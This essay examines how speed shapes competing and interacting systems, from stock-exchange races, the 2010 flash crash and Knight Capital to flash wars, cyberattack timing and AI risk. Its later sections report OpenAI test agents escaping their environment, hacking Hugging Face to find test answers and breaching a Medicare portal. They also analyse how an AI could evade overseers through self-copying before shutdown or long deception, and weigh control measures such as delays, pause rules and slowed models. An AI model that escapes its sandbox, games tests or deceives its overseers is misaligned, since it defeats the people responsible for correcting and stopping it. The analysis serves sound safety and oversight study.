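The biologist's cells take two weeks to grow however fast she thinks, but a rival can speed up too. Gwern Branwen, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, describes a robot hand that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It sees which shape the person's hand is starting to form and makes the one that beats it, slightly late but too quickly for the person to respond. The robot has no strategy and only has to recognise three shapes, yet it may win every time. It could also lose every time to another robot that reacted a little faster.

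Speed has this effect whenever two systems race for a single prize. Systems that keep reacting to one another pose a different danger, which is that an error can grow before anyone outside has time to assess it.

### Why each side keeps paying for speed

Suppose two firms compete for £4 million a year, and each part of it goes to whichever firm reacts first. If they are equally fast, each wins half. Either firm can buy faster equipment for £1 million a year, and if only one does, it wins everything. The table shows what each firm earns after paying for equipment.

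| | B keeps its old equipment | B buys faster equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old equipment | A £2m, B £2m | A £0, B £3m |
| A buys faster equipment | A £3m, B £0 | A £1m, B £1m |

Whatever B does, A earns £1 million more by buying the faster equipment, and the same is true of B. So both buy, and each ends up with £1 million instead of the £2 million it would have earned if neither had bought. When even faster equipment comes on sale, they face the same choice again.

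How much a lead is worth depends on how much luck there is in the race. If each firm's response time varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of σ, a firm with an average lead of L wins a share

Φ(L / (σ√2))

of the races. With σ at 5 microseconds (millionths of a second), a lead of one microsecond wins 56 per cent of races, and a lead of ten wins 92 per cent. The firms' actual response times don't appear in the formula. Cutting a response from 1,000 microseconds to 990 is worth as much as cutting it from 20 to 10, provided the rival was level beforehand.

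### Races on the London Stock Exchange

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in tiny fractions of a second, race one another all day. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share at £10.00, and then news arrives that makes the share worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one firm's message is processed first even if all the firms see the news at the same moment and have the same equipment.

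These races are hard to see in ordinary trading records, which leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all 2.2 billion messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It counts a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same offer at almost the same time and some succeeded while others failed.

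A typical share in one of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. A person takes a quarter of a second to react to a light, which is at least 25,000 times as long. The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races the loser's message reached the exchange first, but random variation inside the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead.

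The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of the trading in these 100 shares. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and, because they entered so many, also accounted for 87 per cent of the losses.

Other investors pay for this indirectly. A firm that posts offers knows it will sometimes be too slow to cancel them, so it leaves a wider gap between its buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races through market rules would cut this cost of trading by 17 per cent. They put the cost of the races at about half a penny for every £100 traded, which is too little to matter much to someone saving for retirement but could add up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated that total from nine weeks on one exchange, and their estimates under other assumptions range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

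Traders need very little reasoning during the races. Aquilina and colleagues describe the opportunities as so "mechanical and obvious" that taking them is mainly a matter of speed. Even so, about a fifth of races lost money when the researchers checked the price a second later, so choosing which races to enter has some value. The harder thinking comes earlier, when engineers design the chips, the trading rules and the microwave links between cities. In the simulated trading by Kang and colleagues, by contrast, the slowest model earned the most because models had to judge which trades were worth making.

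Current language models are far too slow to compete in trading races. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 1,300 microseconds to write one token. Gwern guesses that better hardware, smaller models and languages designed for AI might cut the time to write a program from the 1.5 seconds in one demonstration to about ten milliseconds. That would still be a thousand times longer than a ten-microsecond lead. But such a model could write a new trading rule between races, and simpler machinery could apply it in the next one.

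### How reactions multiply an error

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. Each seller apparently used a program that set its price from the other's. One charged 0.998 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.27 times. Each rule was reasonable if the other seller's price was reasonable. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, until one copy was listed at $23.7 million.

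If each round of reactions multiplies an error by g, then after n rounds an error of size x has become

x × g<sup>n</sup>.

If each round multiplies the error by g, the error dies away when g is below 1, but when g is above 1 it grows until something outside the loop stops it. With g = 1.1, it grows a hundredfold in about 48 rounds, which takes nearly seven weeks at one round a day and about half a second at ten milliseconds a round.

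In this simple model, g is the same at any speed, so speed doesn't determine whether the error grows. A faster loop corrects errors sooner when g is below 1, so fast systems can be very stable most of the time. But if g rises above 1, people have less time to find out what is wrong. The booksellers had weeks to notice the problem, but nobody did for a long time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

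On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. This account follows the edited summary of that report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

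The crash began in the market for E-minis, contracts traded in Chicago whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled traders. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A large mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
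| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in E-minis |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
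| 2:51 | The fund's selling program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The fund's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale had been running. This rule made sense if high volume meant plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders hold only a few thousand contracts at a time, so they soon began passing the fund's contracts back and forth. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 900. If the fast traders' reselling then doubled the volume to 20,000, its target would rise to 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

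By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. The whole sale took 20 minutes, whereas the fund had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale. That sale combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time as well as volume.

The fund's program was therefore fast but lacked a simple piece of judgement, a rule to slow down when the price fell sharply. Such a rule would have weakened the loop, and writing it didn't require exceptional intelligence.

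### Two kinds of pause

The exchange's safeguard pauses trading when trades would move the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Duffy (2010), the chairman of the company that runs the exchange, testified to the US Senate that the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause. During the five-second pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of a day. The price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

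Five seconds is far too short for people to work out why a market is falling. If the pause caused the recovery, it probably did so by interrupting the feedback loop. Buy orders could accumulate without sellers immediately filling them, and trading programs could restart from a single auction price.

Other pauses on the same afternoon made matters worse. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell individual shares had set their own systems to stop if prices moved too far. When these systems stopped, staff had to check whether the data were wrong and how much the firm might lose. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms withdrew from the market, while customers' automatic sell orders kept arriving.

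Some of those orders met only token offers, which firms post at absurd prices because they must quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

The pause in Chicago stopped every trader in the E-mini at once, whereas the firms' separate pauses removed potential buyers while everyone else kept trading. A safeguard that makes sense for one system can therefore reinforce a feedback loop if many systems use it at the same moment.

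### The dispute about the cause

Later research has confirmed parts of the official account and questioned others. In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records identifying the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade to compare how traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash and on the previous three days. The pattern didn't change significantly for high-frequency traders as prices fell, but it did for slower intermediaries. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

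In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. This conclusion and the traders' unchanged trading pattern are both consistent with a feedback loop, in which systems can do damage while following their usual rules.

In 2015 the US government also blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined all the orders, including those that never led to a trade. They found that orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, so it was "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash. They thought the fund's sale and the nervous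 market were enough to explain it. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders later in 2016, but his plea doesn't show how much those orders affected the market on 6 May.

Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* adds another possible cause. Normally, when E-minis become slightly cheaper than the shares they represent, some traders buy E-minis and sell the shares, which connects a seller in Chicago with buyers elsewhere. If this trading breaks down, a large seller can sell only to local buyers (Menkveld, 2017). The evidence that it broke down is suggestive but not conclusive.

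Researchers also disagree about whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data, and returned once they could see from the labels what was wrong. But the delays could equally have been a symptom of the frantic trading. The researchers called these findings preliminary and said the pause might have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The regulators' staff did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash.

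The steep fall ended within seconds of the pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped. But we can't know what would have happened without it, and two possible causes of the recovery occurred at almost the same time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fast system can do great damage without a rival. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had left an old function in the software that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC, the firm made a mistake when installing new code in late July 2012, and on 1 August some orders triggered the old function. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

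Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The missing reasoning was so simple that anyone filling the orders by hand would have stopped after buying the right number of shares. A clerk making the same mistake at one order a minute would have placed 45 wrong orders in 45 minutes, while the system placed about 1,500 a second. Knight's staff still had far more time to react than anyone had in the flash crash. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error. They could have switched off the faulty computer within the 45 minutes, but only if someone had understood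 which one it was.

### The argument about a "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argues in his book *Army of None* (2018) that armed forces could start a "flash war", similar to the flash crash. Each country has a reason to let machines respond without waiting for a person, because its opponent might do so first. Countries also keep their systems secret, so nobody can test in advance how opposing systems will react to each other. If one system classifies a warning shot or a malfunction as an attack and fires back, the other may return fire, and the fighting could spread before political leaders understand how it started.

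He points out that an exchange can stop all trading in a market at once, but no one has that power over two countries at war. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did on 6 May, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A trade takes microseconds, but ships, aircraft and missiles need minutes or hours to reach their targets, so most rounds of a military loop would be much slower. The loop also runs at machine speed only if both sides let machines decide when to fire, because a round that needs a person's approval takes at least as long as the approval. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest for defences against incoming missiles and for attacks on computer networks, where waiting for a person may mean losing.

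No flash war has happened, so researchers have used wargames to study the risk. The research organisation RAND ran one about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides used many autonomous systems. Its report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), found that the speed of these systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. This makes it more plausible that fast systems could cause unintended escalation in a real crisis, but we can't judge how likely that is from a single game whose players had no real lives at stake.

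Machines may also escalate without time pressure. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The simulation waited each turn for every model to answer, so the escalation came from the models' judgement. Giving such a model more time to think might not help, and connecting it to fast weapons would leave people less time to overrule it.

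A common reply to Scharre is that faster machines could give leaders more time to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If detecting it and analysing the warning takes 15 minutes, leaders have 15 minutes left. Faster computers don't change the flight time, so if they cut detection and analysis to five minutes, leaders have 25.

The time is useful only if the people deciding can tell a false warning from a real one. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system quickly but wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would be unlikely to begin with so few.

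Fast machines can give leaders more time to decide when something physical, such as a missile's flight, sets the deadline. When a rival's decision sets it, each side may use the time it saves to act sooner, leaving leaders on both sides with no more time than before. The outcome depends on both how fast the machines are and what countries allow them to do.

### Attack and repair in computer security

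When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used program, attackers race to work out how to exploit it while defenders race to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected computer. If attackers need 10 days and defenders need 30, the computers are exposed for 20 days.

If attackers and defenders both prepare ten times faster, the attackers are ready after one day instead of ten and the defenders after three days instead of 30. The defenders are then exposed for two days instead of 20. But the attackers are still ready first, and if they also work ten times faster once inside, they may do as much harm in two days as they used to do in 20.

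The outcome is worse for defenders if only thinking speeds up. Suppose the attackers' 10 days are all thinking, while the defenders spend 5 days writing the repair and 25 testing and installing it. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the attackers need one day, but the defenders still need 25.5 because testing and installation take as long as before. The exposure rises from 20 days to 24.5. Amdahl's law limits the defenders here as it limited the biologist waiting for her cells.

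In January 2003, a small self-copying program named Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reported that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the program reached at least 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses as fast as it could, without any reasoning. Gwern argues that viruses in general are also very stupid but reproduce too quickly for many of their opponents.

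No human defender could have responded to Slammer while it spread, but Microsoft had published a repair six months earlier that many organisations hadn't installed. A defender who thought a thousand times faster would have gained little by writing that repair sooner. Organisations often delay installing a repair because it might break something else, or because they don't know which of their machines need it. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix newly listed flaws that attackers were already using, normally within two weeks. That deadline is demanding for a large organisation, but it is about 2,000 times as long as Slammer needed to spread.

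Finding an unknown flaw is different, because it usually takes skill and patience. Faster reasoning helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders can start first, an advantage that traders in a race don't have. The makers of a program can examine it before they release it, when attackers don't yet have a copy. If they repair a flaw then, they don't have to persuade thousands of organisations to install a fix.

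## What speed adds to the risk from AI

When an AI system does something unexpected, people have no head start, unlike the makers of a program, who can repair a flaw before attackers have a copy. The outcome may then depend on how quickly people react. In 2013, Yudkowsky named this as one of two main policy questions about fast minds. He asked at what stage events caused by an AI would move too fast for governments, which have great power but take weeks or months to respond, and for individuals, who can respond in minutes or seconds but have much less power. He expected very fast thinking to arrive at some point, but found it hard to guess when.

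An example from the same paper shows how much reaction time can matter. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average. About 0.6 per cent of the new neutrons emerged after a delay, which slowed the reaction's doubling time to two minutes. The team let it grow for 28 minutes and then shut it down. If the neutrons released without delay had been enough on their own to give the same factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and a ten-second hesitation would have allowed a hundred doublings. Yudkowsky suggests that the slow work of building new equipment might hold back an AI's growth as the delayed neutrons held back the pile, though he doesn't claim that AI would behave like uranium.

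### The slow-motion argument

Andrew Critch, a researcher who has spent over a decade explaining the risks of AI, likes to show people a video of a crowd at a station. It is slowed down about a hundred times, by his estimate, so hardly anyone seems to move. He points out that transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells fire, so digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than people. We would look to them like plants or rocks. He argues that people could come to harm in many ways, whether one AI or a whole economy of them controlled the world, much as plants and insects are harmed when people build cities.

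Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people, and the half who saw the video seemed to spend much longer thinking of their own examples of how things could go wrong. This suggests the video is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the argument is right. The figure of ten million also has the weakness Erdil identified, since one tick of a transistor isn't a thought. A factor of a hundred is easier to defend, because GPT-5.6 Sol can already write about 120 times as fast as people speak. Even that would be a large advantage, which one reader compared to a war, or a rivalry between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year.

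Other readers objected that thinking ten million times faster needn't make an AI ten million times more capable, because physical limits determine how long many actions take. Suppose an armed drone needs a human operator's approval to fire. An AI that took over the decision would remove the wait, but the drone would still have to fly, aim and reload. Moving it a hundred times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. These readers wanted an example of an attack that a fast AI could carry out and people couldn't.

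One reply was that a fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once, give each of them its full attention, and consider every sentence from several angles before speaking. It could also earn money online and hire people to do physical work. But much of this advantage comes from throughput, since a thousand copies at ordinary speed could also hold a thousand conversations. Speed adds time to think between sentences. These people would still talk, travel and decide at their usual pace, and any of them might report the call.

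### Which dangers have a deadline

Speed can matter a great deal for one harmful plan and hardly at all for another. Suppose a plan needs h hours of thought at normal speed and w hours of waiting for the world. People need R hours to stop it, which is the sum of the times they take to notice it, decide what to do and act. With a speed-up of k, the plan succeeds before they can stop it if

h/k + w < R.

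Suppose an AI's plan requires 100 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting. It takes 110 hours at normal speed and 20 hours if the AI thinks ten times faster. If people need 48 hours to respond, they can stop the plan at normal speed but not at the faster speed. If they need only 8 hours, they can stop it however fast the AI thinks, and if they need 200, it succeeds even at normal speed. Speed therefore changes the outcome only when the response time is longer than the waiting time but shorter than the thinking and waiting time at normal speed combined.

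The same reasoning gives a rough way to sort the outcomes that people fear.

| Feared outcome | Main limit | What extra speed adds |
|---|---|---|
| An AI uses a security gap before someone closes it | Deadline | Often decides the outcome |
| An AI copies itself elsewhere before its operators shut it down | Deadline | Often decides the outcome |
| An AI invents a new weapon | Accuracy | As much as the returns curve and the necessary experiments allow |
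| An AI deceives its overseers for months | Accuracy | More checking of each answer |

A fast but mediocre system could be dangerous in the first two cases. The Slammer worm did its damage without any reasoning. Inventing a weapon is different, because a system that isn't capable enough will fail at any speed, and one that could succeed may still have to wait for materials and tests.

Long deceptions are hard to sustain because one contradiction can expose them, and investigators can take their time comparing old answers. If an AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each answer, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 answers undetected. If it used extra speed to check its answers and cut the risk in each to 0.01 per cent, its chance of staying undetected would rise to 90 per cent. But checking wouldn't help an AI that misunderstands what its overseers find suspicious.

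Plans that mix the two kinds of task are harder to sort. Deception becomes deadline-limited in a live interview, where a long pause looks suspicious. If composing a consistent lie takes ten seconds of thought and the interviewer expects an answer within half a second, a twentyfold speed-up is enough, and further speed adds little. Inventing a weapon also has a deadline if a rival is close behind or inspectors are due.

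A break-in usually has an accuracy-limited stage followed by a deadline-limited one. The attacker can look for an unknown flaw for months if nobody is watching, but has to hurry after the first alarm. A fast, mediocre system might never find the flaw, but could do great damage if someone told it where to look. It is therefore better to classify each stage of a plan separately than to classify the plan as a whole, since speed at one stage doesn't help if the AI can't complete another.

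### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents running on these models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a test, but advise that they don't need to stop the test |
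| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

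Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents went from a first foothold to wide control of Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. But OpenAI didn't begin stopping the tests until about eight days after that first foothold. Agents working ten times more slowly would have taken control in less than five and a half days, so OpenAI would still have acted too late to prevent it.

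Hugging Face was much closer to catching the agents in time. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the agents had been ten times slower and Hugging Face had responded just as quickly, it might have removed them before they gained wide control. Their speed therefore probably mattered to Hugging Face, even though it made little difference to the company running them.

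OpenAI's main failure in June was deciding not to intervene. Its monitoring raised the alarm one day after agents had taken control of the internal system, and staff correctly traced the activity to a test but didn't think it serious enough to stop. A faster response would have helped on 19 July, when staff took five and a half hours after the alert to stop the tests, and the agents used that time to take over more of OpenAI's own research systems.

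Independent evidence on these decisions is limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review doesn't cover the alert in June or the response from 19 July.

The agents' speed also came partly from how many there were and how long they could keep working. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from a period of four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. One person could keep up that rate for a while, but many agents shared the work and continued through the nights and a weekend. The average also doesn't show any bursts or include actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover.

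Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models helped the company spot the attack, and that AI agents then analysed the attackers' records in hours instead of days. Commercial AI services had refused to process the records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open model on its own computers. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

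### The breach of an Australian health portal

A less damaging incident had much longer delays. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The deputy prime minister described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The table draws on government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

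| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | About an hour |
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 55 days (by 12 August) |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the website | About 29 more days (10 September) |
| The agency's security team sees the email | Almost 36 hours |
| The prime minister's office hears of the breach | Nine days after the email |

An agent a thousand times slower would have taken about six weeks to break in, and could still have finished before OpenAI recorded the breach. So the agent's speed hardly mattered, except that a six-week attempt would have given the website's staff more chances to notice, and they apparently didn't notice the actual break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the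 company's email.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. In other words, it treated the warning as an accuracy-limited task, although a late warning is worth less to the people who need it. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to warn people even when it had only partial information. The agency then lost more time because staff checked the inbox OpenAI had emailed only once a day and often received hoaxes there, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

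The two incidents suggest that an AI needn't be especially fast to act faster than organisations that take days to stop a test or months to send a warning. If those organisations cut their response times to minutes, an attacker's speed would matter more, because slow attackers would start to fail. Neither incident shows how people would cope with a much faster or more capable system.

### Institutions that don't speed up

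Governments may also have to deal with many new problems in quick succession. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this pace, it compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The United States would have begun its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

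If everything sped up equally, including people, history would follow the same course in less time, much as in Hutter's virtual world. The danger comes from unequal acceleration, because human thought and conversation are hard to speed up and many institutions have fixed schedules. If technology advanced ten times faster but people didn't speed up, a government elected for four years would face about 40 years' worth of technological change in one term. People would have as little time to respond as if technology advanced at its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

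Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, wrote that if those involved had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement about something that didn't happen, but it fits the evidence that people reason less accurately when they have to hurry.

It is less certain that faster research would lead to a century of change in a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that slow or expensive experiments would hold back some fields, such as drug development. New technologies also have to spread before they change much, which takes factories, customers and often new laws. But governments could struggle with much less than a tenfold acceleration. Those that already take years to regulate a technology would fall further behind even if new ones arrived only twice as fast.

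AI advisers could help officials understand a problem sooner, but they can't hold an election early or make a parliament trust their advice. Officials who let them decide everything would save time but give up control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends doing some of the work in advance, such as designing institutions for new problems and removing rules that make it hard for governments to use AI.

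### Changing the clock

Stock exchanges have found ways to make small differences in speed less valuable. In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and carry them out together at a single price. Whoever offered the best price would trade, regardless of who had sent an order first within the interval.

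Suppose one firm is faster than another by δ, and auctions take place every τ. The lead matters only if news arrives so late in an interval that the faster firm can respond before the auction and the slower one can't. The chance of this is δ/τ. With a lead of ten microseconds and an auction every tenth of a second, the chance is one in 10,000, so buying faster equipment would be much less worthwhile.

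Batch auctions work because every order has to pass through the exchange. An AI company could similarly hold its agents' emails, payments and changes to important systems, check them, and release them once an hour. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet by routes that nobody had meant to give them, and a delay on approved channels doesn't slow down actions taken through other routes.

A delay helps only if someone can use the time. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but receives prices from other markets without that delay, so it can update some of its customers' orders before a faster trader takes advantage of an old price. If an AI's plan needs 200 outside actions, each depending on the last, an hour's delay before each one adds more than eight days. If nobody checks the actions during that time, the delay only postpones the result. Delays also make agents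 less useful for urgent work, including defending computers against attack.

**Decisions made in advance.** People can respond with much less delay if they decide beforehand what to do. The Chicago exchange's pause in the flash crash worked this way, since nobody had to judge the market before trading stopped. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour require a response and who can pause or end a test. Such a rule might have stopped the tests on 27 June.

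The rule's sensitivity should depend on the cost of false alarms. If a pause costs C, a serious incident costs H, and the pause would prevent the incident, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above C/H. If a pause costs £10,000 and an incident costs £1 million, the threshold is 1 per cent, so a good rule could produce 99 false alarms for every real one. Staff who didn't know this in advance might start to ignore the alarms.

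A company could also require its agents to get fresh permission at regular intervals, and stop them automatically if nobody gives it. The agents would then have to wait for a slow committee instead of continuing to act while it deliberates. This works only if the agents can't disable the mechanism or carry on elsewhere, and if managers don't approve every request out of habit.

### Running an AI slowly

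Another way to gain time is to slow down the AI itself. The experimenter who had GPT-3.5 play StarCraft at different speeds, where it went from always winning to always losing, had earlier proposed this as a way to train and test very capable systems. An AI on a slower computer would think just as well but get less done in a given time. He gave the example of slowing down Einstein's brain so that the theory of relativity took 40 years to produce instead of 10. Less capable overseers could then have time to examine each step and correct the system before it went far wrong.

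If a hostile AI ran slowly, he hoped people could use the extra time to give it better aims. He didn't claim that slowness alone would make it safe, since it might still eventually find a way out and move to faster computers. He also admitted that some differences in quality might be too large for extra time to make up, in which case the overseers still wouldn't understand what they were examining.

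Slowing an AI down helps most when the AI has limited time to do harm. At a tenth of normal speed, a system that could copy itself to another computer in ten minutes of thought would need an hour and 40 minutes, and its operators might stop it first. But a plan that needs 1,000 hours of thought would still succeed if nobody noticed it for 14 months. If overseers wait for the AI to answer each question, it can think for as many steps as before, so slowing it down doesn't make its lies easier to detect. Running more copies could also restore much of the lost throughput.

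Gwern Branwen warned that tests of slowed systems could give a false sense of security. GPT-3.5 hadn't trained at the slower speeds, so the StarCraft experiment may have made slow systems look weaker, and therefore safer, than they can be. He suggested training players from scratch at many speeds, in a game simple enough to make this practical. The experimenter replied that future reasoning models might infer that they were slow and change their strategy. That would make the warning more important, because a system could adapt after its overseers had judged it harmless.

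Yudkowsky had a different doubt, about an AI that is slow despite running on a vast amount of hardware. Such a system probably has inefficient algorithms, which leaves more room to improve them. Suppose an AI uses 100,000 chips to think at a tenth of human speed. If it or its developers found a method that needed only a hundredth as many steps for the same thought, that one software change would make it ten times faster than a person on the same chips, and its overseers would lose their extra time. Yudkowsky was unsure how likely this was, but he thought that deliberately building a slow AI on a huge computer might amount to giving it extra hardware to use once its algorithms improved.

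His doubt applies less to a small system that its operators slow down, for example by making it wait after each token, because they needn't give it any spare hardware. But the operators would have to keep the limit in place while rival companies offered faster models and customers paid extra for them.
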